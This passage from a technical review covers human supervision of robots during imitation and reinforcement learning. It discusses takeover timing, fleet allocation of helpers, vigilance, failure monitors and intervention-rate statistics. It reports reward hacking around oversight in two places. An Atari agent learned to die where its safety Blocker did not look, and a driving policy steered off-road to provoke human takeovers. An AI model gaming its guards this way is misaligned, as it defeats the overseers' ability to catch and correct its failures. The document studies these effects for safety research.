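After trying HG-DAgger, SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, people rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 to 5. They rated both lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for the other two. They found it hard to follow three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in very similar states frustrated them. The ratings cover only two of the six NASA-TLX items and relied on people's memory of each method.

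The results support using well-chosen requests for help when a person supervises several robots, but HG-DAgger might be less tiring when there is only one robot to watch. The simulator also paused until the person pressed a key, so a slow response did no harm. On a real robot, the mug could slip while the person was finding the controls.

### Sharing people among many robots

With enough robots, several may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score at every step and assigns free people to the robots with the highest scores. A person stays with a robot for a minimum number of steps, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help.

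Their preferred rule puts robots that have already failed first, because these stand idle until someone resets them. Robots whose policy is uncertain come next, followed by those that a separate network predicts are likely to fail soon. At the start of training, failed robots instead wait while people teach the others, since resetting a robot with a poor policy mostly gives it another chance to fail.

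The researchers compare rules by return on human effort, the fleet's total reward divided by the human time spent helping, adjusted for the number of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots and ten programmed supervisors, their rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of other rules. The gains were small when two people remotely supervised four real arms that pushed blocks. People often had several equally good pushes to choose from, so the policy could be uncertain when it did not need help.

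If a robot in trouble gets a low score, it continues until it fails and then waits for a reset. A correct request for help can also go unanswered when too few people are available. If 100 robots each need help 12% of the time, they need 12 people on average, so ten cannot keep up.

Hoque and colleagues also assume that people switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation. This sets L to zero in the LazyDAgger formula, which leaves out a major burden of supervising a fleet. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding how to allocate help than for estimating how many robots one person can manage.

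### Requests triggered by force

Huang and colleagues' connector-plugging robot pauses for help when it meets an unexpected force, and it doesn't need a separately trained monitor to do this. Its policy predicts the forces and torques at the gripper along with the next movements. Fifty times a second, a program adds up the differences between these predictions and the measured values and compares the total with a threshold.

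Huang and colleagues tested the trigger on five tasks with 50 samples each, and chose each threshold so that it caught every failure. On average, 98.8% of the trigger's alarms were correct, compared with averages of 73% to 76% for three other signals, including errors in the predicted position. Because the thresholds were chosen this way, the tests don't show how many failures the trigger would miss on new connectors or sockets.

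The trigger suits insertion, where a mistake usually produces an unexpected force. It could miss a plug that stops just short of the socket, or a mug that hangs at a tilt without touching anything. The robot would then continue the wrong movement, though its springy controller would soften a later collision. Huang and colleagues suggest that one person could supervise several robots this way, but they did not test this or measure workload.

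### Giving routine corrections to a program

UniIntervene++, by Lin and colleagues, replaces most human corrections during reinforcement learning. A learned agent repeatedly chooses what controls the robot next: the policy in training, a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, or a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The agent estimates the future reward from each choice and subtracts a penalty for using the controller or the program.

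The agent regularly runs the policy without the helpers for a while, because it could not measure the policy's improvement if the helpers always stepped in. If the policy performs as well as a reference demonstration, these periods become longer.

On five real tasks, HIL-SERL needed human control for 54% of training steps, while UniIntervene++ needed it for 0.77% and raised average success from 84% to 90%. With UniIntervene++, the robot still had help on 56% of the steps, but nearly all of it was automated. On the ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as it learned.

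Part of the burden moves from the operator to the engineer, who has to prepare the task-specific program and a way to locate the objects. The researchers tried removing the program on two tasks, and the policy never succeeded on either.

If the agent leaves the policy in control at the wrong time, the attempt may fail, and the agent can learn from the result. In an unsafe situation, a person has to override the robot, which mostly happened early in training. That person must be watching, but Lin and colleagues report neither the watching time nor the workload, so the 0.77% measures only the person's time in control.

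### Who has tested these methods

Most of the evidence comes from programs, researchers or experienced operators:

| System | Teachers | Evidence from novices |
|---|---|---|
| BlenDAgger | Two of the authors, then 14 novices | Collection time, workload and the resulting policies, on a real arm |
| SafeDAgger | A program | Only as a comparison in the ThriftyDAgger study |
| LazyDAgger | Programs, and a person for the fabric task | Only as a comparison in the ThriftyDAgger study |
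| ThriftyDAgger | An expert, then ten users of varied experience | Interventions, task success, mental demand and frustration, in simulation |
| Fleet-DAgger | Programs, and two people for the block task | None |
| Force-triggered requests | Programs in simulation, people on the real robot | None |
| UniIntervene++ | Automated helpers, with a person for overrides | None |

More people have tried plain DAgger, including the 42 who taught a simulated car in the MIND MELD study.

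The ThriftyDAgger study showed that novices could answer requests from three simulated robots while doing something else, but it did not test policies trained on their corrections. The BlenDAgger study did test policies trained on novices' corrections, and they improved less than policies trained by experts. That study lasted a single two-hour session, so it doesn't show how much practice would narrow the gap.

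## Safety while the data are collected

A tired or distracted teacher can fail to notice that the robot is about to break something. How much this matters depends on who controls the robot during data collection.

### What can go wrong with each method

In DAgger, a half-trained policy moves the robot, and when β is zero, the teacher's labels cannot stop it from hitting something. The danger is greatest in the first rounds, when the policy is at its worst. A larger β gives the teacher more control and makes collection safer, but Kelly and colleagues point out that tuning β on a real robot is risky because some values may be unsafe.

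In practice, researchers add human supervision. The pilot in the drone experiment could take over to prevent a crash, and a safety driver monitored Kelly and colleagues' test car throughout, with every method. On real hardware, DAgger may therefore depend on human takeovers for safety even though it does not need them to collect data.

In DART, a competent person controls the robot, and the main danger is the noise. On the simulated Humanoid, the noise reduced the teacher's reward by 5%, while DAgger's policies lost over 80%. Reward is only a rough measure of safety, though, since a robot that stands still also receives little.

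The engineer can limit the noise before anyone switches the robot on. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. At each step, the probability of a push larger than three standard deviations along a given axis, in either direction, is about 0.27%, so a 300-step rollout has a 56% chance of containing at least one. Capping the noise removes these large pushes. Keeping noise out of the gripper's opening and closing, as in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, also prevents the robot from dropping the mug at random.

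In human takeover, the policy acts as it does in DAgger, but a teacher is ready to stop it, so most accidents happen only if the policy does something dangerous and the teacher reacts too late. With robot-gated requests, where a monitor decides when to ask for help, a person may not be watching when the monitor misses a problem.

### Whether a takeover comes in time

Suppose the arm carries the tilted mug at 0.25 metres per second, and the teacher can first see the tilt when the mug is 50 cm from the peg. After the teacher takes over, the arm brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The distance it covers before it stops is:

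distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react. In that time, the arm travels 50 cm, and it needs another 3 cm to brake, so the takeover comes too late to keep the mug from hitting the peg.

Research on cars gives a wider range of reaction times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. They measure takeover time from this request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. In a separate analysis of the research literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, with means for individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Applied to the mug, these times give:

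| Reaction time | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 0.15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds | 32 cm | 18 cm |
| 2 seconds | 53 cm | 31 cm |
| 2.72 seconds | 71 cm | 42 cm |

At 0.25 metres per second, the teacher must react within about 1.9 seconds to save the mug, and only the fastest of these three reactions is quick enough. At 0.15 metres per second, the limit is about 3.3 seconds and all three are quick enough, but collection takes longer.

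An average reaction time is a poor basis for choosing the robot's speed. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so some drivers need much longer than the average. The driving times are also measured from an alert, whereas a teacher watching a robot gets none and has to notice the problem first. However, the teacher's hands may already be on the controls, while a driver may have been watching a video.

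Stopping in time may not be enough. Liang and colleagues calculated, from the warning times that researchers have recommended for cars, that drivers need about 6 seconds after taking over to complete the manoeuvre safely. A robot arm can often stop instead, but an arm that is pouring water or holding up a shelf cannot always stop safely.

Another way to give the teacher more time to react is to show where the robot is heading. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displayed a simulated car's predicted path for the next second, so that a person could step in before a crash. The person controlled the car for 29% of 10,000 steps, and the trained policy then reached its destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best other method. This does not show that the display made training safer, because the method also trains on the predicted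 states. One second of warning would also be too short for a teacher who needs two seconds to react.

### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

An early experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), tested whether a human guard could prevent every catastrophe while reinforcement learning programs trained on three Atari games. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

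For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it did this job for the rest of the program's training.

Without a guard, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker as the guard, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

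Road Runner was harder partly because a program that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level and collect more points there than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

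Penalties without blocking worked less well. The programs kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, and in Pong the cause appeared to be forgetting. Once a program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it saw few examples of the danger, and its probability of moving there sometimes rose again to as much as 0.3.

The method needs a lot of human time when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as:

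human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. After the program had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with that trained program would have raised the total to about 110 days. A robot arm that has already learned from demonstrations may pose a similar problem, since it makes fewer dangerous mistakes for a classifier to learn from.

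Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, in games slow enough for the person to react. A tilted mug can meet these conditions if the arm moves slowly and the mug is still in the gripper.

### Counting crashes in simulated driving

Later researchers kept a person in charge throughout training. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, in which a person supervises a simulated car and takes the wheel when necessary. The policy learns to prefer the person's actions to its own rejected ones, and to avoid actions that lead to a takeover. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) simplified the idea with PVP, which assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads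 these values to earlier states by reinforcement learning.

Both groups counted crashes during training. SAC, PPO and TD3 are reinforcement learning methods without a human guard. IWR, from Mandlekar and colleagues, gives corrections half of the total weight. The last column shows how often the trained policy reached its destination without help.

| Study | Method | Training steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Test success |
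|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Peng and Zhou | HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| | HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| | IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| | SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| | PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |
| Peng and colleagues | PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| | HACO | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| | HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 5% |
| | IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
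| | TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |

PVP had about a twentieth as many crashes as TD3 but slightly more per step, so most of its advantage came from needing fewer steps. The per-step comparison may understate what the guard achieved, because TD3's average includes many steps after it had learned to drive fairly well. A better test would run the same early policy with and without a guard, which neither group reports doing. The rates for HG-DAgger and IWR are also hard to compare with the others, because both methods began with about 30,000 steps of ordinary human driving.

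HACO had 30 crashes and an 83% success rate in one study, but 130 crashes and a 14% success rate in the other. Li, Peng and Zhou used a steering wheel, while Peng and colleagues used a keyboard for these tests, which may explain part of the difference. Each experiment involved one person, and the researchers ran most of the human-guarded comparisons only once.

Li, Peng and Zhou also prove a bound on the risk during training. A simpler version shows the main idea. Let h be the probability that the person's own action is unsafe when the person is in control. Let m be the probability, at any step, that the policy does something unsafe and the person lets it through. Then over n steps:

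expected number of unsafe actions ≤ n × (h + m)

With h = 0.0003 and m = 0.0007, the bound is 30 unsafe actions in 30,000 steps. Even if the guard never misses a mistake, the first term remains. In Peng and colleagues' study, a person driving alone crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000.

The original theorem measures missed interventions by how many of the possible unsafe actions the person would let through, not by how often the policy chooses one of them. Its proof holds only if the policy spreads its choices widely enough. A policy can instead keep repeating a single dangerous action that the guard does not recognise, much as the Road Runner program did.

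A policy can also learn to depend on human takeovers. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed the penalty for causing takeovers, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road, because leaving the road triggered a takeover and the person's actions had high values. Without a person to take over, the policy never reached its destination.

Erratic policies are also harder to supervise. Peng and colleagues found that people became very tired when the policy chose its actions partly at random. The car jittered, and people struggled to respond when it suddenly swerved. PVP therefore uses a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

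### How attention falls as failures become rarer

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the vigilance decrement as a gradual decline in a person's ability to monitor the surroundings and detect rare but critical signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that in Mackworth's early experiments, people watching a radar-like display for occasional signals became markedly less accurate within the first 30 minutes.

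Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss two possible reasons why people come to report fewer signals. They may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want more evidence before they respond. Similarly, a person teaching a robot might overlook the tilted mug, or see it but wait too long to be sure before responding.

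Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers respond to a failure after several uneventful trips. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 45 people supervised a simulated self-driving car on five 25-minute drives. The car handled everything for 22 of them and prompted the other 23 to take over five times per drive. A monitoring system warned all the drivers if they looked away from the road for too long.

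Late in the last drive, the car failed without warning. It ignored a speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barrier, about twice the average takeover time in the literature. The results were:

| Response to the failure | No earlier requests (22 drivers) | Regular requests (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
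| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who were used to taking over reacted significantly faster and trusted the car less. The number of drivers who collided differed by only one between the groups, which could easily be chance. The researchers also ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, so differences between the participants may have contributed to the results.

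Nkusi and colleagues warn that as cars improve, drivers will have fewer reminders of what the car cannot do, which could make the remaining failures more dangerous. A more reliable system can still cause fewer accidents overall if the teacher doesn't miss too many of its mistakes. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in 200 of 1,000 rollouts and the teacher misses 2% of these mistakes, resulting in 4 accidents. If a better policy makes only 20 such mistakes, there are 2 accidents when the teacher misses 10% of them and 6 when the teacher misses 30%.

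### How far this carries over to robot arms

None of these vigilance and driving studies involved a person teaching a robot arm, so their numbers are only a rough guide. Conditions are quite different in the early rounds of teaching, when a rollout often lasts a minute or two and resetting the scene gives the teacher a break from watching. The policy also fails often, which reminds the teacher to pay attention, as with the drivers whose cars regularly prompted them to help.

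The later rounds look more like the driving experiment. In the I3L study, people took over much less often by the fourth round. With UniIntervene++, automated helpers make nearly all the corrections, but Lin and colleagues still keep human takeover as a safety backup. A person in this role has little to do for long periods and may not be ready to react when the helpers fail.

Robot arms also have some dangers of their own, because the teacher may not be able to see a grip that is a few millimetres off, or the arm may block the view. But an engineer can slow an arm down, limit its force and keep people out of its reach, which is harder to do with a car in traffic. These measures reduce the harm when the teacher reacts too late.

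Short sessions and regular breaks would be sensible precautions, given the vigilance research. A team could also occasionally stage a harmless failure to check that the teacher still responds, though the driving study does not test this.

### Dangers of the handover

Taking control can itself cause an accident. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with too little time to take over tend to overreact, which can put them in serious danger. A teacher who sees the mug at the last moment may similarly jerk the arm away from the peg and into something else.

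People who share control can also overcorrect for reasons other than perceived lag. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that pilots who sense that they have less control over an aircraft often respond more strongly, so that the pilot and the control system counteract each other. They also note that switching between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. For example, the policy may steer a car safely to the left of an obstacle and the person may steer safely to the right, but rapid switching between them could drive the car into it.

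Delay in remote control makes overcorrection worse. Suppose the gripper is 1 cm too far to the right, and at every step the teacher moves it by the full error shown on the screen. Without delay, one correction is enough. If the image is one step old, the teacher keeps correcting an error after it is gone, and the gripper's distance to the right of the target, in centimetres, runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 without settling. If the image is two steps old, the swings grow, reaching 2 cm to the left and then 4 cm to the right.

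Smaller corrections help when the image is delayed. If the teacher corrects only half of the visible error in an image that is one step old, the gripper overshoots by 2.5 mm and then settles. But delay still leaves less time to react. At 0.25 metres per second, the gripper travels another 7.5 cm during a 0.3-second delay.

The equipment can also cause a sudden movement, for example when the robot swings towards a leader arm that has not moved with it. Handing back control is another risk, because the policy may resume from an unfamiliar position. RaC avoids this handover by ending the rollout after the correction.

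Frequently switching control can also disrupt training. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), reinforcement learning gradually became unstable when a safe controller often interrupted the policy. The researchers attribute this to abrupt jumps in the data between the policy's actions and the controller's. The controller was a program, so the result may not apply to people, who usually keep control for longer.

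## Reliability and oversight of the trained policy

Once training ends, the teacher may stop watching the robot. The teacher's corrections can make the policy less likely to tilt the mug, and can also help train a monitor, a program that detects a tilted mug while the robot is working. But neither a better policy nor a better monitor ensures that someone can stop the arm before the mug hits the peg. A team can improve the policy, the monitor or the ability to stop the arm without improving the other two.

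### HG-DAgger's measure of doubt

HG-DAgger produces a simple monitor along with the policy. Kelly and colleagues build the policy as an ensemble of neural networks and measure how much their commands differ, much as ThriftyDAgger does to detect unfamiliar states. They call this disagreement "doubt". If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their steering and speed commands for an observation o, then:

doubt(o) = √(v₁² + v₂²)

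With variances of 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05.

Each time the teacher takes over, the program records the doubt at that moment. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these values, so after 40 takeovers it is the mean of the last ten. This leaves out the earlier values, which come from policies that were less like the final one.

To test the doubt threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car in two groups of states, one with doubt below the threshold and one with doubt above it. In both groups, the nearest obstacle in each lane was less than 8 metres ahead.

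| Measure | Doubt below the threshold | Doubt above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Average length of a departure | 1.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Collisions were 12 times rarer and road departures 20 times rarer when the car started where doubt was below the threshold. Part of this difference may come from the starting positions, which covered a 12-metre-wide strip on a road with two 3-metre lanes. Some starts were therefore off the road, where doubt was probably high.

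The researchers also used doubt to map safe and dangerous areas around the real test car in 40 random layouts of simulated obstacles. The learned threshold was close to the best possible. In an example layout, tripling it made dangerous areas look safe, and dividing it by three made safe areas look dangerous.

The car can be unsafe even when doubt is low. Below the threshold, it still collided about once every 1.6 kilometres, and networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. The threshold is also an average, so many of the takeovers used to calculate it, perhaps half, happened at lower doubt, and an alarm set at the threshold would not have sounded for them. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the policy, and left switching to a more cautious controller for future work.

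### Monitors that learn from takeovers

HG-DAgger uses takeovers only to set the threshold. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), which extends Sirius, uses them to train the monitor itself. A classifier learns to treat the states just before each takeover as failures, so it can learn to recognize trouble without the robot having to fail.

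A second network generates 200 possible futures for the next ten steps. The monitor requests help if these futures look unlike the demonstrations, or if the classifier repeatedly predicts a failure. A person watches throughout the first of three rounds to provide the labels, and after that responds to requests.

The researchers compared this monitor with ThriftyDAgger, keeping the number of interventions about the same. In the third round, the robot and the person together had these success rates:

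| Task | Sirius monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88% |
| Threading (simulated) | 99% | 78% |
| Coffee-pod packing (real robot) | 93% | 58% |
| Gear assembly (real robot) | 83% | 70% |

These figures show how well the robot and the person work together, not how well the policy works alone. ThriftyDAgger raised many false alarms when the gripper opened or closed, because its ensemble's predictions differed on the exact timing.

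The monitor's alarms matched a person's judgement only loosely. In a separate test, an operator watched each rollout and marked the steps where the robot was failing. The number of steps that both the operator and the monitor marked, divided by the number that either marked, was between 0.21 and 0.32. For example, if each marks 20 steps and 8 of them are the same, the score is 8/32, or 0.25. An early but useful alarm also lowers the score, so a low score does not always mean that the monitor missed a failure.

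Each task had only one operator, so the monitor learned from one person's judgment of when something was going wrong. It can also miss problems that person missed, such as the low grip that later tilts the mug.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to many tasks at once with a system called Sirius-Fleet. Over three rounds, the policy's success without help rose by 13% across 12 simulated tasks and by 45% across 10 real ones. With help, success was above 95% in both settings. Five operators took part, and the tasks were slow enough for them to correct most errors by remote control.

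Sirius-Fleet becomes less sensitive to unfamiliar states as people intervene less. It measures how far each state lies from familiar ones and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a percentile cut-off. According to the published curve, the cut-off excludes the furthest 22.5% of reference states when a person is in control throughout, and the furthest 5.5% when the robot is. This avoids needless requests for help when the policy has improved, but the monitor also becomes less sensitive if interventions fall because the person has become careless.

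### Alarms with a statistical guarantee

A monitor usually scores each moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction uses successful rollouts to set that threshold, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using 19 successful rollouts. It takes the highest score from each rollout and uses the largest of these 19 scores as the threshold. If the next successful rollout happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm.

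The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the sets of 19 rollouts that the team might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 14% chance that the actual rate is above 10%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the main condition, that new rollouts come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Moving the robot to another kitchen can break this condition. Retraining the policy can also break it, so a team would need new calibration rollouts after every round of corrections.

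Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several scoring methods that learn to detect failures from successes alone. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing would score 50%. The best scoring method for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

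The real robots folded towels and wiped up spills. The researchers then introduced a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of the usual white or grey. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most of the scoring methods did worse and sometimes flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. The successful rollouts were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Resetting the thresholds with successful rollouts from the new conditions helped, but a team can do this only if it knows that conditions have changed.

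*EqC* (2026) makes a related criticism of monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes. A capable policy may handle such a scene well, and a takeover then only interrupts the policy.

Missed failures can be a bigger problem than false alarms. In *MOON* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, the monitor's false-alarm rate in new buildings was 13%, against a target of 10%. But the monitor raised no alarm in 44% of the failures.

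*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, a failure detector that reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. The test used F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running the model π0 under new lighting, clutter and objects, SAFE scored 0.41, lower than the 0.73 that calling every rollout a failure would have scored.

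The researchers then added rollouts with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. With a second model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 obtained by always predicting failure. Each score is an average over nine alarm settings, including some very strict ones, so a well-chosen setting might score higher. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data do not restore the formal guarantee.

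Such tests often include very few real failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the best monitor on a stove task caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm on one of eight successes. With so few failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%. On a task with cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those rollouts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

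### Whether an alarm helps

On the stove task, the alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That is about how long the Sirius operator needed to react, but reacting in time is useful only if the task can still be saved.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to estimate a policy's chance of success from different points in a task. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, then restarted from each saved state several times. In some restarts the policy continued directly, while in others a script first made the arm pause, put down anything it was holding and back away. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%.

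The vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 rollouts. Only 14 of these failures had a state from which the policy could recover by continuing, but 34 had a recoverable state when the script was also an option. The last recoverable state typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that detected lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average, which was usually too late. A skilled teacher might have rescued some of the other 32 rollouts, but the study did not include human help.

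Unnecessary alarms can also cost more than the useful ones save. Suppose the robot stops and starts again after every alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give each reset a cost of 1 and the running time of a typical successful rollout a cost of 0.1. In 1,000 rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT:

- About 137 fail. The progress monitor catches 88% of them and stops each about 87 steps early, saving time worth about 11 resets in total.
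- Each false alarm costs about 1.24, for the reset and the new attempt.
- The monitor therefore breaks even at about 9 false alarms in the 863 successful rollouts, or 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, which is about 63 false alarms.

In terms of time alone, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Every failure in the study was a rollout that ran out of time, but a team should accept many more false alarms if a missed failure could break a mug or injure someone. An alarm also takes much less time if a person just glances at the camera and lets the robot carry on, as Sirius-Fleet allows.

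The study also found a flaw in the usual tests of monitors. All the failed rollouts ran to the time limit, so they were longer than the successful ones. A score that only counted elapsed steps therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, without any information about what the robot was doing.

### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

Teams often treat fewer takeovers as evidence of a better policy. The number of takeovers also depends on the person:

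takeovers = mistakes × share the teacher catches + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose the policy makes 20 serious mistakes in 100 rollouts. In the first week, a nervous teacher catches 18 of them and takes over another 12 times to be safe, which makes 30 takeovers. A month later, the teacher is used to the robot, catches 14 of 20 mistakes and takes over unnecessarily twice. Takeovers have fallen from 30 to 16 although the policy has not changed, and missed mistakes have risen from two to six.

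Differences between people have the same effect. For example, the three I3L teachers began with quite different intervention shares. Gao and colleagues also point out that fewer interventions can mean a person withheld help the robot needed.

When a teacher takes over, the team can't see what the policy would have done on its own. If the teacher straightens a tilted mug, for example, the policy might have done the same a second later. In a simulator, researchers can restore the state and let the policy continue, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did after alarms. On a real robot, the team has to run separate tests in which nobody intervenes.

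Self-driving cars provide the longest public record of this problem. Since 2014, California has required companies that test such cars to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the lowest disengagement rate for any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. It also warns that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed.

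Other studies support this concern:

- *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research in which drivers who trusted the car less took over sooner. In another study it reviews, disengagements started by the car became less common while those started by drivers stayed frequent.
- *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that test drivers took over 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after an alert, on average. Researchers expect this time to grow as drivers become more comfortable.
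- *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, because safety in these tests also depends on how quickly and correctly the driver reacts.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* also cites an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements. This could mean that most of the takeovers were unnecessary or that the drivers were very good at preventing accidents, but the reports don't show which.

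Comparing companies is even harder. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that their reporting practices vary. A company that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements than one that stays on easy roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

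California has since dropped the measure. The state's DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included routine and precautionary takeovers. The replacement counts only driver takeovers after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. The department finalised the new rules on April 28, 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

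The department also proposed reports of hard braking, defined as a loss of speed of at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can detect this without anyone judging whether the braking was necessary. A robotics team could similarly count dropped objects and excessive contact forces, and test the policy without human intervention. The intervention rate would still be a useful measure of how much work the person does.

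### What success rates can prove

The success rate without human help is a better measure of reliability, but most studies run too few rollouts to measure it precisely. In the I3L study, the policy for preparing breakfast bowls succeeded in 24 of 25 rollouts, or 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99.9%.

In daily use, a robot at the low end of this range (80% success) fails at one bowl in five, while one at the high end (99.9%) fails at one in a thousand.

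A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Rollouts without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Running time at 40 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 17 minutes |
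| 300 | 1% | 3.3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 33 hours |

The running times leave out resets. For rare disasters, the rule requires an impractical amount of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a similar figure of 275 million. At the time, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles.

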